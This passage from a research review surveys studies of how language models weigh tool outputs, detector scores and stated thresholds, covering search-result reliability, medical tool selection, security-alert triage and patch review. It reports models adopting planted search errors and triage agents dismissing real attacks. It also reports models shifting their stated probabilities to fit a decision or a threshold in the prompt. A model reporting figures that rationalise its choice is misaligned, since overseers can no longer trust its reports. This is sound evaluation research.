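Yang and colleagues also attached a reliability label to every search result and told the models to consider it. Results marked "Low" had an adoption rate of 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for "High" and 75.4% for no label. On matched questions, the 4.4-point difference between "Low" and "High" was statistically significant. Numerical labels had less effect. The adoption rate was 71.5% for a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the prompt didn't mention the labels, none of them had a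 significant effect on average.

If a rating of 0.10 meant that one result in ten was right, the models should have ignored those results and answered from memory, which was right about half the time. But the prompt didn't explain what the number meant, and every result in a search carried the same rating, so the models had no better-rated source to choose. An operator who wants to stop a model from adopting low-rated results would do better to enforce that outside the model, for example with a decision rule in code.

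Further training gave only limited gains. Only one of the four main methods Yang and colleagues tested reduced adoption in all three models they trained. Its largest reduction was 4.7 percentage points, in Qwen3-30B, but it also lowered that model's accuracy by 1.7 points when search worked properly.

### Whether stronger models defer more

Wang and Vemuri conclude that stronger models defer more. In their experiment, agreement with the graph network rose from 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. Yang and colleagues find that larger models generally adopt fewer errors. For example, Gemma-4-31B adopted 66% of plausible search errors, while the 12-billion-parameter version adopted 79%. Turning on reasoning reduced the adoption rate from 76% to 58% for the largest Qwen3 model.

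These results are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and Vemuri counted agreement across all cases, on a task where the tool was better than the language model. Their smallest working model disagreed more often because it used the tool badly, and its accuracy was 12 to 28 points below the graph network's. Among models that could use the tool properly, agreement barely changed with size.

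Yang and colleagues counted adoption only where the tool was wrong. In most of their tasks, a stronger model knows more facts or calculates better, so it has more reason to doubt the tool. A capable model should closely follow a tool that is better than it, but depart from the tool when the model has better information. Larger models don't always do this better, as GPT-OSS-120B adopted slightly more arithmetic errors than GPT-OSS-20B.

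In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models rely on others to the right degree. They wrote 324 simulated scenarios in which a model makes three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a task, check the work or pay for a backup. The prompt states every probability and cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best action at each step.

GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 314 scenarios, or 96.9%. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. A common mistake was testing too often. In 32 scenarios where testing a partner first was not worth the cost, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss from later decisions by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it.

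Claude Sonnet 5 thus relied too little on its partners in this experiment but adopted 59% of the planted errors in Yang and colleagues' search test. Because it erred in both directions, a single level of trust can't describe its behavior. The next section covers language models that overrule security alerts, where relying too little on the detector can be the worse mistake.

A model can evidently rely on its partner to a near-optimal degree when it knows how reliable the partner is and how serious each error would be. Also giving the model the calculated probabilities helped less than one might expect. In a subset of scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes when given them, but made five new ones.

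### Trust in algorithms and experts

An orchestrator may also treat a prediction differently depending on who made it. People often distrust algorithms, even accurate ones. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) adapts two experiments on this tendency to language models. In the first, models rated their trust in a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks, without any information about performance. In the second, they saw ten past predictions by each, with the outcomes, and bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm for the next case. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%.

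In mid-2024, eight models rated human experts higher than algorithms but bet on the algorithm too often. Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. On average, the newer models rated experts and algorithms almost equally and bet much better. The table gives the probability of betting on the more accurate predictor in a typical task, calculated from the coefficients of their regression models.

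| Models | Human more accurate | Algorithm more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The older models' preference for the algorithm disappeared when both predictors were called algorithms, so it came from the name. In the newer models, the remaining preference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Larger models chose better in both years, which again suggests that stronger models are better at judging which predictor to rely on.

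Newer models can therefore use a track record if they have one. But this test was easy, because ten cases are usually enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 50%, though not from 85%. It also only required models to identify the better predictor overall. An orchestrator that already has the better detector needs to identify which of that detector's outputs to doubt.

### Learning which tool to trust

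Training can teach an agent where each tool tends to fail. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) did this for questions about chest X-rays. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, consulted two medical models, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B. When they disagreed during training, the agent tried trusting one or the other and received a reward if its final answer was correct. Over many examples, it could learn which tool to trust for which kind of question.

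On 618 multiple-choice questions, MedGemma alone was right 66.7% of the time and Lingshu 70.2%. An untrained agent that consulted both scored 69.3%, slightly worse than always adopting Lingshu's answer. In one example, the agent appears to have chosen Lingshu's wrong answer because it came with a more detailed analysis. The trained agent scored 73.8%.

The gain came largely from questions on which the tools disagreed and one of them was right. Huai and colleagues' percentages imply 174 such questions. Lingshu must have been right on about 98 of them and MedGemma on about 76 to account for the difference in their overall scores. The untrained agent chose correctly on 94 and the trained agent on 111. The trained agent therefore got about 13 more right than it would have by always trusting Lingshu, but it still chose the wrong tool more than a third of the time. On the largest group of questions,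 it was right in only 56% of these conflicts.

*Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that combines probabilities, which makes it more like an orchestrator that reads scores. Several X-ray models each return a probability that a finding is present, and the agent then gives its own. The main part of its reward is one minus the Brier score for the case, which encourages it to report the true probability. An answer of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the finding is present and 0.36 if it is absent. The agent earns another 0.1 if it is right when the majority of the tools it consulted is wrong, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong when the majority is right. Agreeing with the majority has no effect on this part of the reward. On average, the agent therefore gains from this part by overruling the majority only when it is more likely to be right than the majority is. The bonus and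 the penalty are the same size, so this part treats a missed finding and a false alarm as equally serious.

Gan and colleagues also trained more often on cases where the tools disagreed, because the agent can learn little about which tools to trust when all of them are right. They report average gains of 7.5% in accuracy and 6.8% in F1 across seven datasets.

Both methods need cases with known answers, and what the agent learns applies to specific versions of the tools. If a vendor updates a tool, the agent may keep trusting it on questions where the tool has become the weaker source.

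## When the language model overrules a detector: security alerts

Companies run detectors on their networks to look for signs of intrusion, and most of the alerts are false. Analysts triage the alerts by reading the events behind each one, then closing it or escalating it for a fuller investigation. Researchers and vendors are now giving this job to language models. The models in the previous section often accepted a tool's output too readily, but a model that triages alerts has to overrule the detector most of the time to be useful.

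*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a measurement from one security operations centre, where detectors raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks caused 0.01% of them, or roughly two to thirteen a day. Another 27% came from attempts that failed, and 49% from activity that matched a detection rule but had a legitimate business reason. If only the true attacks need a response, a model that closed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time and miss every attack.

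### How many attacks the model closes

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company of 200 people, based on Google's public descriptions of its systems. Detectors turn the company's logs into signals, and a program combines the signals about each person, device or service into a risk score between 0 and 1. When the score is high enough, the program raises an alert.

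A language model then receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as a person's role, usual hours and whether they are on call. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gives a confidence score. The system closes the alert if the label is "benign" and the confidence is at least 0.7. Otherwise, it sends the alert to an analyst.

The main experiment covered a day and a half of simulated activity with 73 attacks. The detectors caught 39 of the attacks and raised 114 alerts, 49 of them false. For 59 of the alerts, the events shown to the model included part of an attack. An attack is lost if the model closes every alert about it. Recall is the share of all 73 attacks that still have an open alert after triage.

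| Triage | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 | 0.41 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks the detector had caught. Canale ran the test in November 2026, so outdated models don't explain the missed attacks. Invented evidence doesn't explain them either, because neither model cited an event that was not in the alert. On real attacks, more than half of the events they cited belonged to the attack, so the models often looked at the right events and judged them harmless.

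Background information helped. Without it, flash-lite's recall fell from 0.30 to 0.21 at the same rate of false alarms.

### When the filter is worth having

Over the day and a half, Gemini 4 removed 44 false alarms and lost 12 attacks. The filter therefore reduces total cost only if a missed attack costs less than 44 / 12, or about 3.7, times as much as a false alarm. Flash-lite removed 45 false alarms and lost 17 attacks, so its limit is about 2.6. At the fraud example's costs of 100 per false alarm and 1,000 per missed attack, Gemini 4 would save 4,400 and lose 12,000. A missed attack almost certainly costs more than four false alarms, so in this simulation the company would be better off without the filter.

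The limit depends heavily on how common attacks are. It equals the number of false alarms per detected attack, times the share of false alarms the filter removes, divided by the share of attacks it loses. For Gemini 4, that is (49 / 39) × 0.90 / 0.31, or about 3.7. Canale notes that the simulation contains far more attacks than a real company would face. With 999 false alarms per detected attack and the same error rates, the limit would be about 2,900. If a false alarm costs $10 of an analyst's time, the filter would pay for itself as long as the average missed attack costs less than $29,000. The filter might therefore be acceptable for nuisance attacks on a test server but not for the theft of customer data.

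A company with 100,000 alerts a day can't review them all, so it has to compare the language model with other ways of shortening the queue. One is to improve the detectors. On nearly the same simulated data, a program that also shared risk between linked people, devices and services caught 67% of attacks within ten false alarms a day, without a language model. (Canale chose the cut-off for that result in hindsight.)

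Another option is to restrict which alerts the model may close. Canale tried letting flash-lite close an alert only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9. This caught six of the 17 lost attacks but let through seven more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed attack is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Costs hidden in a training reward

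Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to triage alerts, first on labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an alert about a real attack. Sending an alert for review earned 0.5 points if the attack was real and 0 if it was a false alarm.

Under these rewards, if p is the probability that the alert is real, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending it to review earns 0.5p. Closing therefore has the higher average reward when p is below 0.4. By the threshold formula, a threshold of 0.4 means that a missed attack counts as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

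Canale tested the model on 83 alerts from attack types left out of its training. After learning from labelled examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed 57% to 86% across four runs. A second pass through the labelled examples reduced the share to 13%.

The low threshold may explain the extra closures, but a follow-up test was inconclusive. Canale raised the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5, which lowers the threshold to 15%. Wrongful closures fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 67% to 70% in another. The training method compares several answers to the same alert and rescales the differences between their rewards. If each answer is either a closure or a review, the rescaling cancels out the larger penalty.

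The trained models also output a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, because every training example contained that value. Canale recommends calculating confidence outside the model's text. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) does this by pairing a trained triage model with a separate calibrator that estimates the probability that the model's verdict is correct.

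### Why agents dismiss real attacks

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) examined why such mistakes happen. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The agents had to search the logs for evidence themselves. All five agent designs ran on GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and each dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made at most three searches before answering, did best, catching 134 attack alerts and raising one false alarm.

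Agents tended to treat an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when they found some. An empty search is evidence against an attack only if it is more common for harmless alerts than for real ones. Tsegai and colleagues' counts imply that, across the five designs, roughly a fifth of investigations found nothing, whether the alert was real or false. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, so an empty search should hardly have affected the verdict.

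Asking an agent to review its own work also introduced more mistakes than it corrected. One design corrected 16 wrong verdicts and introduced 79, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. Another corrected 25 and introduced 132, mostly by dismissing attacks it had caught.

The agents also did not check more carefully before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though someone may never look at a closed alert again. Four of the five designs had found fewer records on average when they closed an alert than when they escalated one.

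Tsegai and colleagues then built a system of three agents to address these problems. One investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

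Most of the improvement came without the debate. F1 was 0.744 for the best of the original designs. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone reached 0.917 and the full system reached 0.952, but the difference between those two scores could be due to chance. The investigator is told that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm and that finding no related events doesn't make an alert harmless. It is also allowed more searches than the simplest design, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. The full system did equally well with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B, but its F1 was only 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B.

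### Test sets with too many attacks

Unmodified models did much better in other tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 real and 50 false network alerts, each with a recording of the traffic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified all 50 real alerts and rejected 46 of the false ones. GPT-5 identified 48 and rejected all 50.

Suppose Claude performed equally well on 100,000 alerts, of which one in 1,000 is real. It would escalate all 100 real alerts and 8% of the 99,900 false ones, or 7,992. Its precision, the share of escalated alerts that are real, would be 100 / 8,092 = 1.2%, compared with 50 / 54 = 93% in the test.

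The same calculation applies to *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent at Amazon Web Services on 475 real and 319 false alerts from simulated cloud incidents. The agent detected 97.1% of the real alerts and rejected 73.4% of the false ones. The last column of the table shows what each system's precision would be if one alert in 1,000 were real and its error rates stayed the same.

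| System | Real alerts in the test | Real alerts escalated | False alerts escalated | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4, simulated company | 57% | 58% | 10% | 88% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, network alerts | 50% | 100% | 8% | 93% | 1.2% |
| Amazon's agent, cloud incidents | 60% | 97% | 27% | 84% | 0.4% |
| Three-agent system, replayed logs | 18% | 97% | 1.2% | 95% | 7.6% |

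A filter with a precision of 1.2% can still be useful. If Claude really caught every attack, analysts could review about 8,100 alerts instead of 100,000 without missing any attacks. But they would still find about 80 false alarms for every real attack.

GPT-5 rejected all 50 false alerts in the first test and all 30 in a second, but its true error rate on false alerts could still plausibly be as high as 3.7%. If one alert in 1,000 were real, that error rate would mean a precision of about 2.5%. GPT-5 would have to reject around 3,000 false alerts without a mistake to show that its error rate is below 0.1%.

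The error rates may not apply in other settings. Jajodia and colleagues gave the model a short recording that contained the relevant traffic, while Tsegai and colleagues' agents had to find their evidence. Canale also filled the simulation with harmless activity that resembles attacks, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

Begimher and colleagues state that their share of false alerts, 40%, is close to what security teams see in practice. *The Exclusion Ratchet* reports a very different share, and Begimher and colleagues built some of their real attacks from incidents that had turned out to be false alarms. The base rate also depends on where alerts are counted, since a queue that analysts have already filtered contains a much higher share of real attacks than the detectors' raw output. A company therefore needs to test a triage model at the point where it will use it.

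### How SIR-Bench weights missed attacks

Begimher and colleagues combine the detection rate D and the rejection rate R into one score:

score = 10 / (9 / D + 1 / R)

This is a weighted harmonic mean that gives detection nine times the weight of rejection. The formula printed in the paper reverses the weights, but the reported scores fit this version. The agent scored 0.942, compared with about 0.86 for human analysts, who typically detect 85% to 90% of real attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alerts.

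Begimher and colleagues give two reasons for the weighting. The first concerns the consequences of errors, since a missed attack leaves the intruder inside the network, while a false alarm only wastes time. The second concerns the agent's reasoning. They argue that an agent that dismisses a real attack has probably reasoned superficially or invented something, while one that escalates a harmless alert was probably just being cautious.

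Despite the weight of nine, one missed attack in the test counts as much as about 3.5 false alarms. This ratio follows from the numbers of real and false alerts in the test and from the score's formula, in which one percentage point of detection matters about as much as five points of rejection near the agent's results. In a queue where one alert in 1,000 is real, the same formula would equate one missed attack with about 5,100 false alarms. A company that knows what each type of error costs would do better to multiply the expected number of each by its cost and add the results.

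The weighting can also favour agents that would overwhelm analysts. An agent that caught every attack but escalated 60% of false alerts would score 0.87, slightly more than the human analysts scored.

### Whether the detector's score affected the verdict

Canale gave the models the risk score and the name of the rule that raised the alert, but didn't tell them how often that rule had been right before or what the score meant. The score was not a calibrated probability, and its Brier score of 0.24 was barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Jajodia and colleagues' alerts included a priority level. Tsegai and colleagues' alerts included a severity level, such as 3 out of 15, and their agents could look up how often a rule had fired but not how often its alerts had been real.

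None of these experiments changed the score or the rule's record while keeping the events the same, so they don't show whether either affects a verdict. The reliability labels in the previous section had only a small effect, but they described search results, not detectors.

A rule's past precision should strongly affect how the model handles its alerts, because it gives the base rate for them. Suppose the events behind an alert are 50 times as likely in an attack as in normal activity. If one in 1,000 of the rule's past alerts was real, the probability of an attack is 4.8%. If half of them were real, it is 98%. With an escalation threshold of 9.1%, the model should close the alert in the first case and escalate it in the second, even though the evidence is the same.

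In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, the name of the rule that triggered an alert almost determined whether the alert was an attack. Two rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no false ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than any of the agents did. The agents couldn't have learned this, because they had no record of past outcomes, and the pattern may not hold on another network. But a company that has triaged alerts for years would have such a record, and could include each rule's past precision in the prompt.

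## Whether a stated probability or threshold governs the decision

Researchers have tested whether a number affects a model's decision by putting a probability, a threshold or both in a prompt and recording what the model chose. When the prompt includes both, the model should act if the probability is at or above the threshold.

A single choice can't show why a model broke this rule. Suppose an orchestrator has a fraud probability of 15.4% and a threshold of 9.1% but lets the payment through. It may have compared the 15.4% with 50%, or replaced it with a lower estimate of its own. Comparing many choices can distinguish these explanations, because an orchestrator that uses a 50% threshold passes every payment scored below 50%, while one that makes its own estimates passes some payments and blocks others with the same score.

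In the experiments below, the probability came from patient statistics, the experimenter or the model itself, but never from a deployed detector, so applying the results to orchestrators is an extrapolation.

### Inferring error costs from choices

The threshold formula also works in reverse. Someone who acts on every case above probability p* and on none below it behaves as if

c_FN / c_FP = (1 − p*) / p*

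An orchestrator that blocks payments when the probability of fraud is 20% or higher treats a missed fraud as four times as bad as a wrongly blocked payment. To infer how a model weighs the two errors, researchers usually ask it for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither answer influences the other. They then look for the probability at which the decisions switch.

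Real choices are noisy, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, fitted a smooth curve. For a choice between acting and not acting, it is

probability of acting = 1 / (1 + exp(−[p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP]))

The bracket is the expected cost of not acting minus the expected cost of acting. With costs of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the model acts half the time at a probability of 9.1% and 91% of the time at 30%. With costs of 100 and 10, it still acts half the time at 9.1%, but the switch from not acting to acting is almost abrupt. Only the ratio of the costs therefore reflects the model's priorities, while their size reflects how consistent its choices are. The fitted costs are the ones that make the observed choices most probable.

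This method assumes that the model acted on the probability it stated. If the model states 30% but acts as if the figure were 10%, the method will underestimate how much weight the model gives to missed illness. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10% in the stated probabilities changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. That check doesn't cover stated probabilities that are consistently too high or consistently too low.

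Implied costs can help show whether a bad decision comes from a poor estimate or a poor threshold. In a published test, the consumer service ChatGPT Health recognised only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service. Its probabilities ranked emergencies above other cases very well, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. When the prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times as costly as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, and unnecessary referrals did not increase.

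Much of the failure therefore seems to occur when the service turns probabilities into actions. But a threshold that was too high can't fully explain it, because lowering the threshold would normally increase both kinds of referral. The service's decisions must also have been partly inconsistent with the model's probabilities, or its undisclosed instructions must have made it worse.

### Adding a probability to the prompt

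The revealed-preferences study covered four diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. The models, all from 2025, were GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. One prompt gave only the patient's description. Others added the language model's own estimate from a separate conversation, how bad each error would be, or a reference probability calculated from patient records or a specialist's statistical model.

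The table gives the share of decisions that were optimal for the relevant probability and the costs implied by the model's choices.

| Model | Description only | With reference probability | With own estimate | With costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 89.8% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 98.8% | 94.5% | 73.7% |
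| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 76.7% |

When the prompt included a probability, GPT-5 with high reasoning and DeepSeek R1 followed it almost perfectly. A model's own estimate adds no new information about the patient, so the improvement must come from having an explicit number in the prompt. This is encouraging for orchestrators, which also receive their scores in the prompt.

A consistent model can still use the wrong threshold. The penalties are fitted to the same choices they are meant to explain, so a model that always deferred would be perfectly consistent with a deferral penalty of zero. Some of the models deferred on almost every case when they had only the description.

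Supplying a probability also changed the penalties implied by the models' decisions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 2 for a missed illness and 0.05 for deferring. The best policy is to rule out the illness below 2.5%, diagnose it above 95% and defer in between. If the penalty for deferring is 0.2 instead, the range for deferral shrinks to between 10% and 80%. When the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less, as if the penalty for deferring had risen, although the prompt contained nothing about penalties. For an orchestrator, deferring would often mean sending a case to a person, so adding a detector's score to the prompt could unintentionally reduce human review.

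Yamin and colleagues then tested whether they could predict how much a better probability would reduce the losses from wrong decisions. They first replaced the model's estimate with the reference probability and assumed that its implied costs would stay the same. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual changes in loss. The correlation rose to 0.75 when they also used the implied costs fitted to the new decisions, but this gave the predictions an unfair advantage because those were the same decisions whose losses they were predicting. The first result is more informative because it shows that an operator who adds a more accurate score to a prompt can't assume that everything else about the model's decisions will stay the same.

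Asking a model for its error costs doesn't reliably reveal them either. The costs models reported explained only 24% to 60% of their decisions, and models usually overstated the weight they gave to missed illness. Stating the desired costs in the prompt generally moved the implied costs in the right direction, but GPT-5's moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

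### Stating the probability and the threshold together

The most direct test gives the model both a probability and a threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) showed models a factual question with their own earlier answer. The prompt stated a probability that the answer was correct, from 20% to 95%, and told the model to withhold the answer if that probability was below a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%. The model should therefore give an answer with a stated probability of 70% when the threshold is 50%, and withhold it at the other two thresholds.

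Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. A model that switched its decisions gradually around the correct thresholds could score as low as 0.22, but this average is well below that.

The reasons differed between models. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3's decisions depended about as much on their own judgment of the answer as on the stated probability. They may have applied the threshold to a number other than the stated probability, which could be reasonable if they had relevant information about the question. OLMo 3's decisions depended almost entirely on the stated probability but hardly changed with the threshold, which suggests that it failed to apply the rule.

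When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182. The Tulu 3 versions improved most, from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. They could partly apply the rule, but a real case in the prompt made them worse at it. Two larger models did better with the question present, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31, although on only 20 questions. No model in the study had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how frontier models would do.

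### Three ways to state the same threshold

An operator can state a threshold directly, give the error weights that imply it, or describe the decision as a bet. Suppose a bet wins r points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, accepting the bet has a non-negative expected value when p × r ≥ 1 − p, which means p ≥ 1 / (r + 1). Weighting a false negative r times as heavily as a false positive implies the same threshold. A threshold of 33.3%, a false negative weighted double and a bet at 2:1 should therefore all lead to the same choice, unless the model is risk-averse.

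Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models with such matched instructions, using thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The models decided whether to screen patients for kidney disease, whether to vote out a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment to favour. Each model answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each domain. Twelve questions used the matched instructions, one asked for a decision without them, and three asked in different ways how likely the event was.

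Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single underlying probability for each case explained all of a model's answers, and they fitted these probabilities to the answers. For each instruction, they then estimated the probability at which the model acted half the time. If the model followed the instruction, that probability should match the stated threshold.

Stronger models' implied thresholds were closer to the instructed ones. Among three models compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra's were closest, followed by Qwen3 32B's and then Gemma 3 4B's. The weaker models also used different thresholds for equivalent instructions, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action under a stated threshold. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

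All four instructed thresholds were below 50%, so this experiment doesn't show whether a model would hold back if told to act only when nearly certain. The triage study used stated thresholds from 9% to 91%. In it, Yamin and colleagues tested six models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, each at three reasoning settings, on 1,248 versions of medical cases. The models generally followed the thresholds closely with reasoning turned on. With it turned off, their implied thresholds mostly stayed in a narrow, low range, so they recommended emergency care too readily even when the stated threshold was 91%.

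Results were similar when the prompt gave error costs instead, though GPT-5.4 followed these even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, particularly when one error was 10 or 100 times as bad as the other. They therefore only partly met the standard in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), which argues that decision-theoretic reasoning requires both the right direction and the right size of change.

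Even a model that follows the threshold makes poor decisions if its probabilities are poorly calibrated, as most were in the triage study. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could choose the threshold from a modest sample of its own reviewed cases. As with the thresholds fitted to Jev's scores, this can work without correcting the probabilities if the scores rank cases well and their relationship to outcomes stays stable.

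### Bets and displayed odds

A higher threshold for bets isn't necessarily a reasoning error, since a cautious person may refuse a gamble with a positive expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered nine models a choice between a gamble and a certain amount with the same expected value. Most took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of these trials. They showed little of the strong loss aversion typical of people. Describing an orchestrator's decision as a bet could therefore introduce caution that the operator didn't intend, so a stated threshold is safer.

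*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to odds they can see. A coin was hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and the model guessed the box's colour and staked a share of its points. The ratio of colours varied from 6:4 to 9:1, so a guess of the more common colour had a 60% to 90% chance of winning. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

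All five language models almost always chose the more common colour, which people often failed to do at 6:4. But the models' stakes changed much less with the odds than people's did. O4-mini and DeepSeek R1 staked about 90% at every ratio, and GPT-4o generally stayed below 50%. Li and colleagues fitted a choice model to this behaviour and found that all five distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely outcomes as more likely than they were and unlikely ones as less likely.

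A constant stake can be the right choice. If a correct guess wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, a player who wants the highest expected score should stake as much as possible at every ratio, much as o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 did. A player who wants to maximise the long-run growth of their points should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of them, where p is the probability of the more likely outcome. That is 20% at 6:4 and 80% at 9:1. GPT-4o's moderate stakes fit neither goal. These models could identify the more likely outcome without adjusting their stakes to its probability. An orchestrator needs to make that adjustment if it decides how much money to hold back, but not if it only blocks or passes payments.

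### When the threshold changes the probability

Orchestrators may report a probability and a decision in the same answer. A threshold in the prompt should affect only the decision, because it is not evidence about the case. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for models that reviewed software patches. Each model estimated the probability that a patch would fail its tests, then accepted or rejected the patch.

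One version of the prompt treated accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one as equally bad, and instructed the model to reject patches with a failure probability of at least 50%. The other treated accepting a bad patch as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one and lowered the threshold to 9.1%. Everything else stayed the same.

Under the high-cost prompt, Grok-4.3's decisions matched its own reported probabilities in 98% of cases, GPT-5.5's in 97% and Mistral-medium-3.5's in 88%. But across these three models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the probabilities reported for the same patch differed between the two prompts by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points.

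Most of that difference is ordinary variation, because models also gave different answers when given an identical prompt twice. Changing the threshold and costs added 4 to 7 points to this variation for Grok, GPT-5.5 and Mistral. For DeepSeek, it added only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

The effect on decisions was still large. The test had one good and one bad patch for each of 200 software issues, so rejecting every patch costs 1 per issue. The table shows the average cost per issue under the high-cost rule. For the last two columns, code applied the 9.1% threshold to the models' reported probabilities.

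| Model | Model's own decisions | Code, probabilities from high-cost prompt | Code, probabilities from equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Each accepted bad patch costs 10, so GPT-5.5, with a figure of 3.53, must have given at least a quarter of the bad patches a failure probability below 9.1%. With the equal-cost prompt, no model gave more than 2.25% of all patches a probability that low. Raising the cost of accepting a bad patch thus made the models report very low risks more often. The low costs in the last column come from rejecting nearly every patch, not from good judgment about individual patches.

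A model may decide to accept a patch and then report a probability that justifies the decision, or its reported probability may shift towards a number in the prompt. Mistral reported the threshold as its probability for 37 of 80 patches that a second model had marked as clear, but never did so for the same patches when the prompt didn't contain the threshold. Kudum and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

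The diagnosis tasks showed a similar effect. A model's repeated estimates for the same patient typically differed by 9 to 11 percentage points, while adding error costs to the prompt shifted them by 11 to 22. An operator who wants a risk estimate should therefore ask the model for it before mentioning the threshold or the costs. Agreement between a reported probability and a decision is also weak evidence that the probability governed the decision.

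### Using more than the stated number

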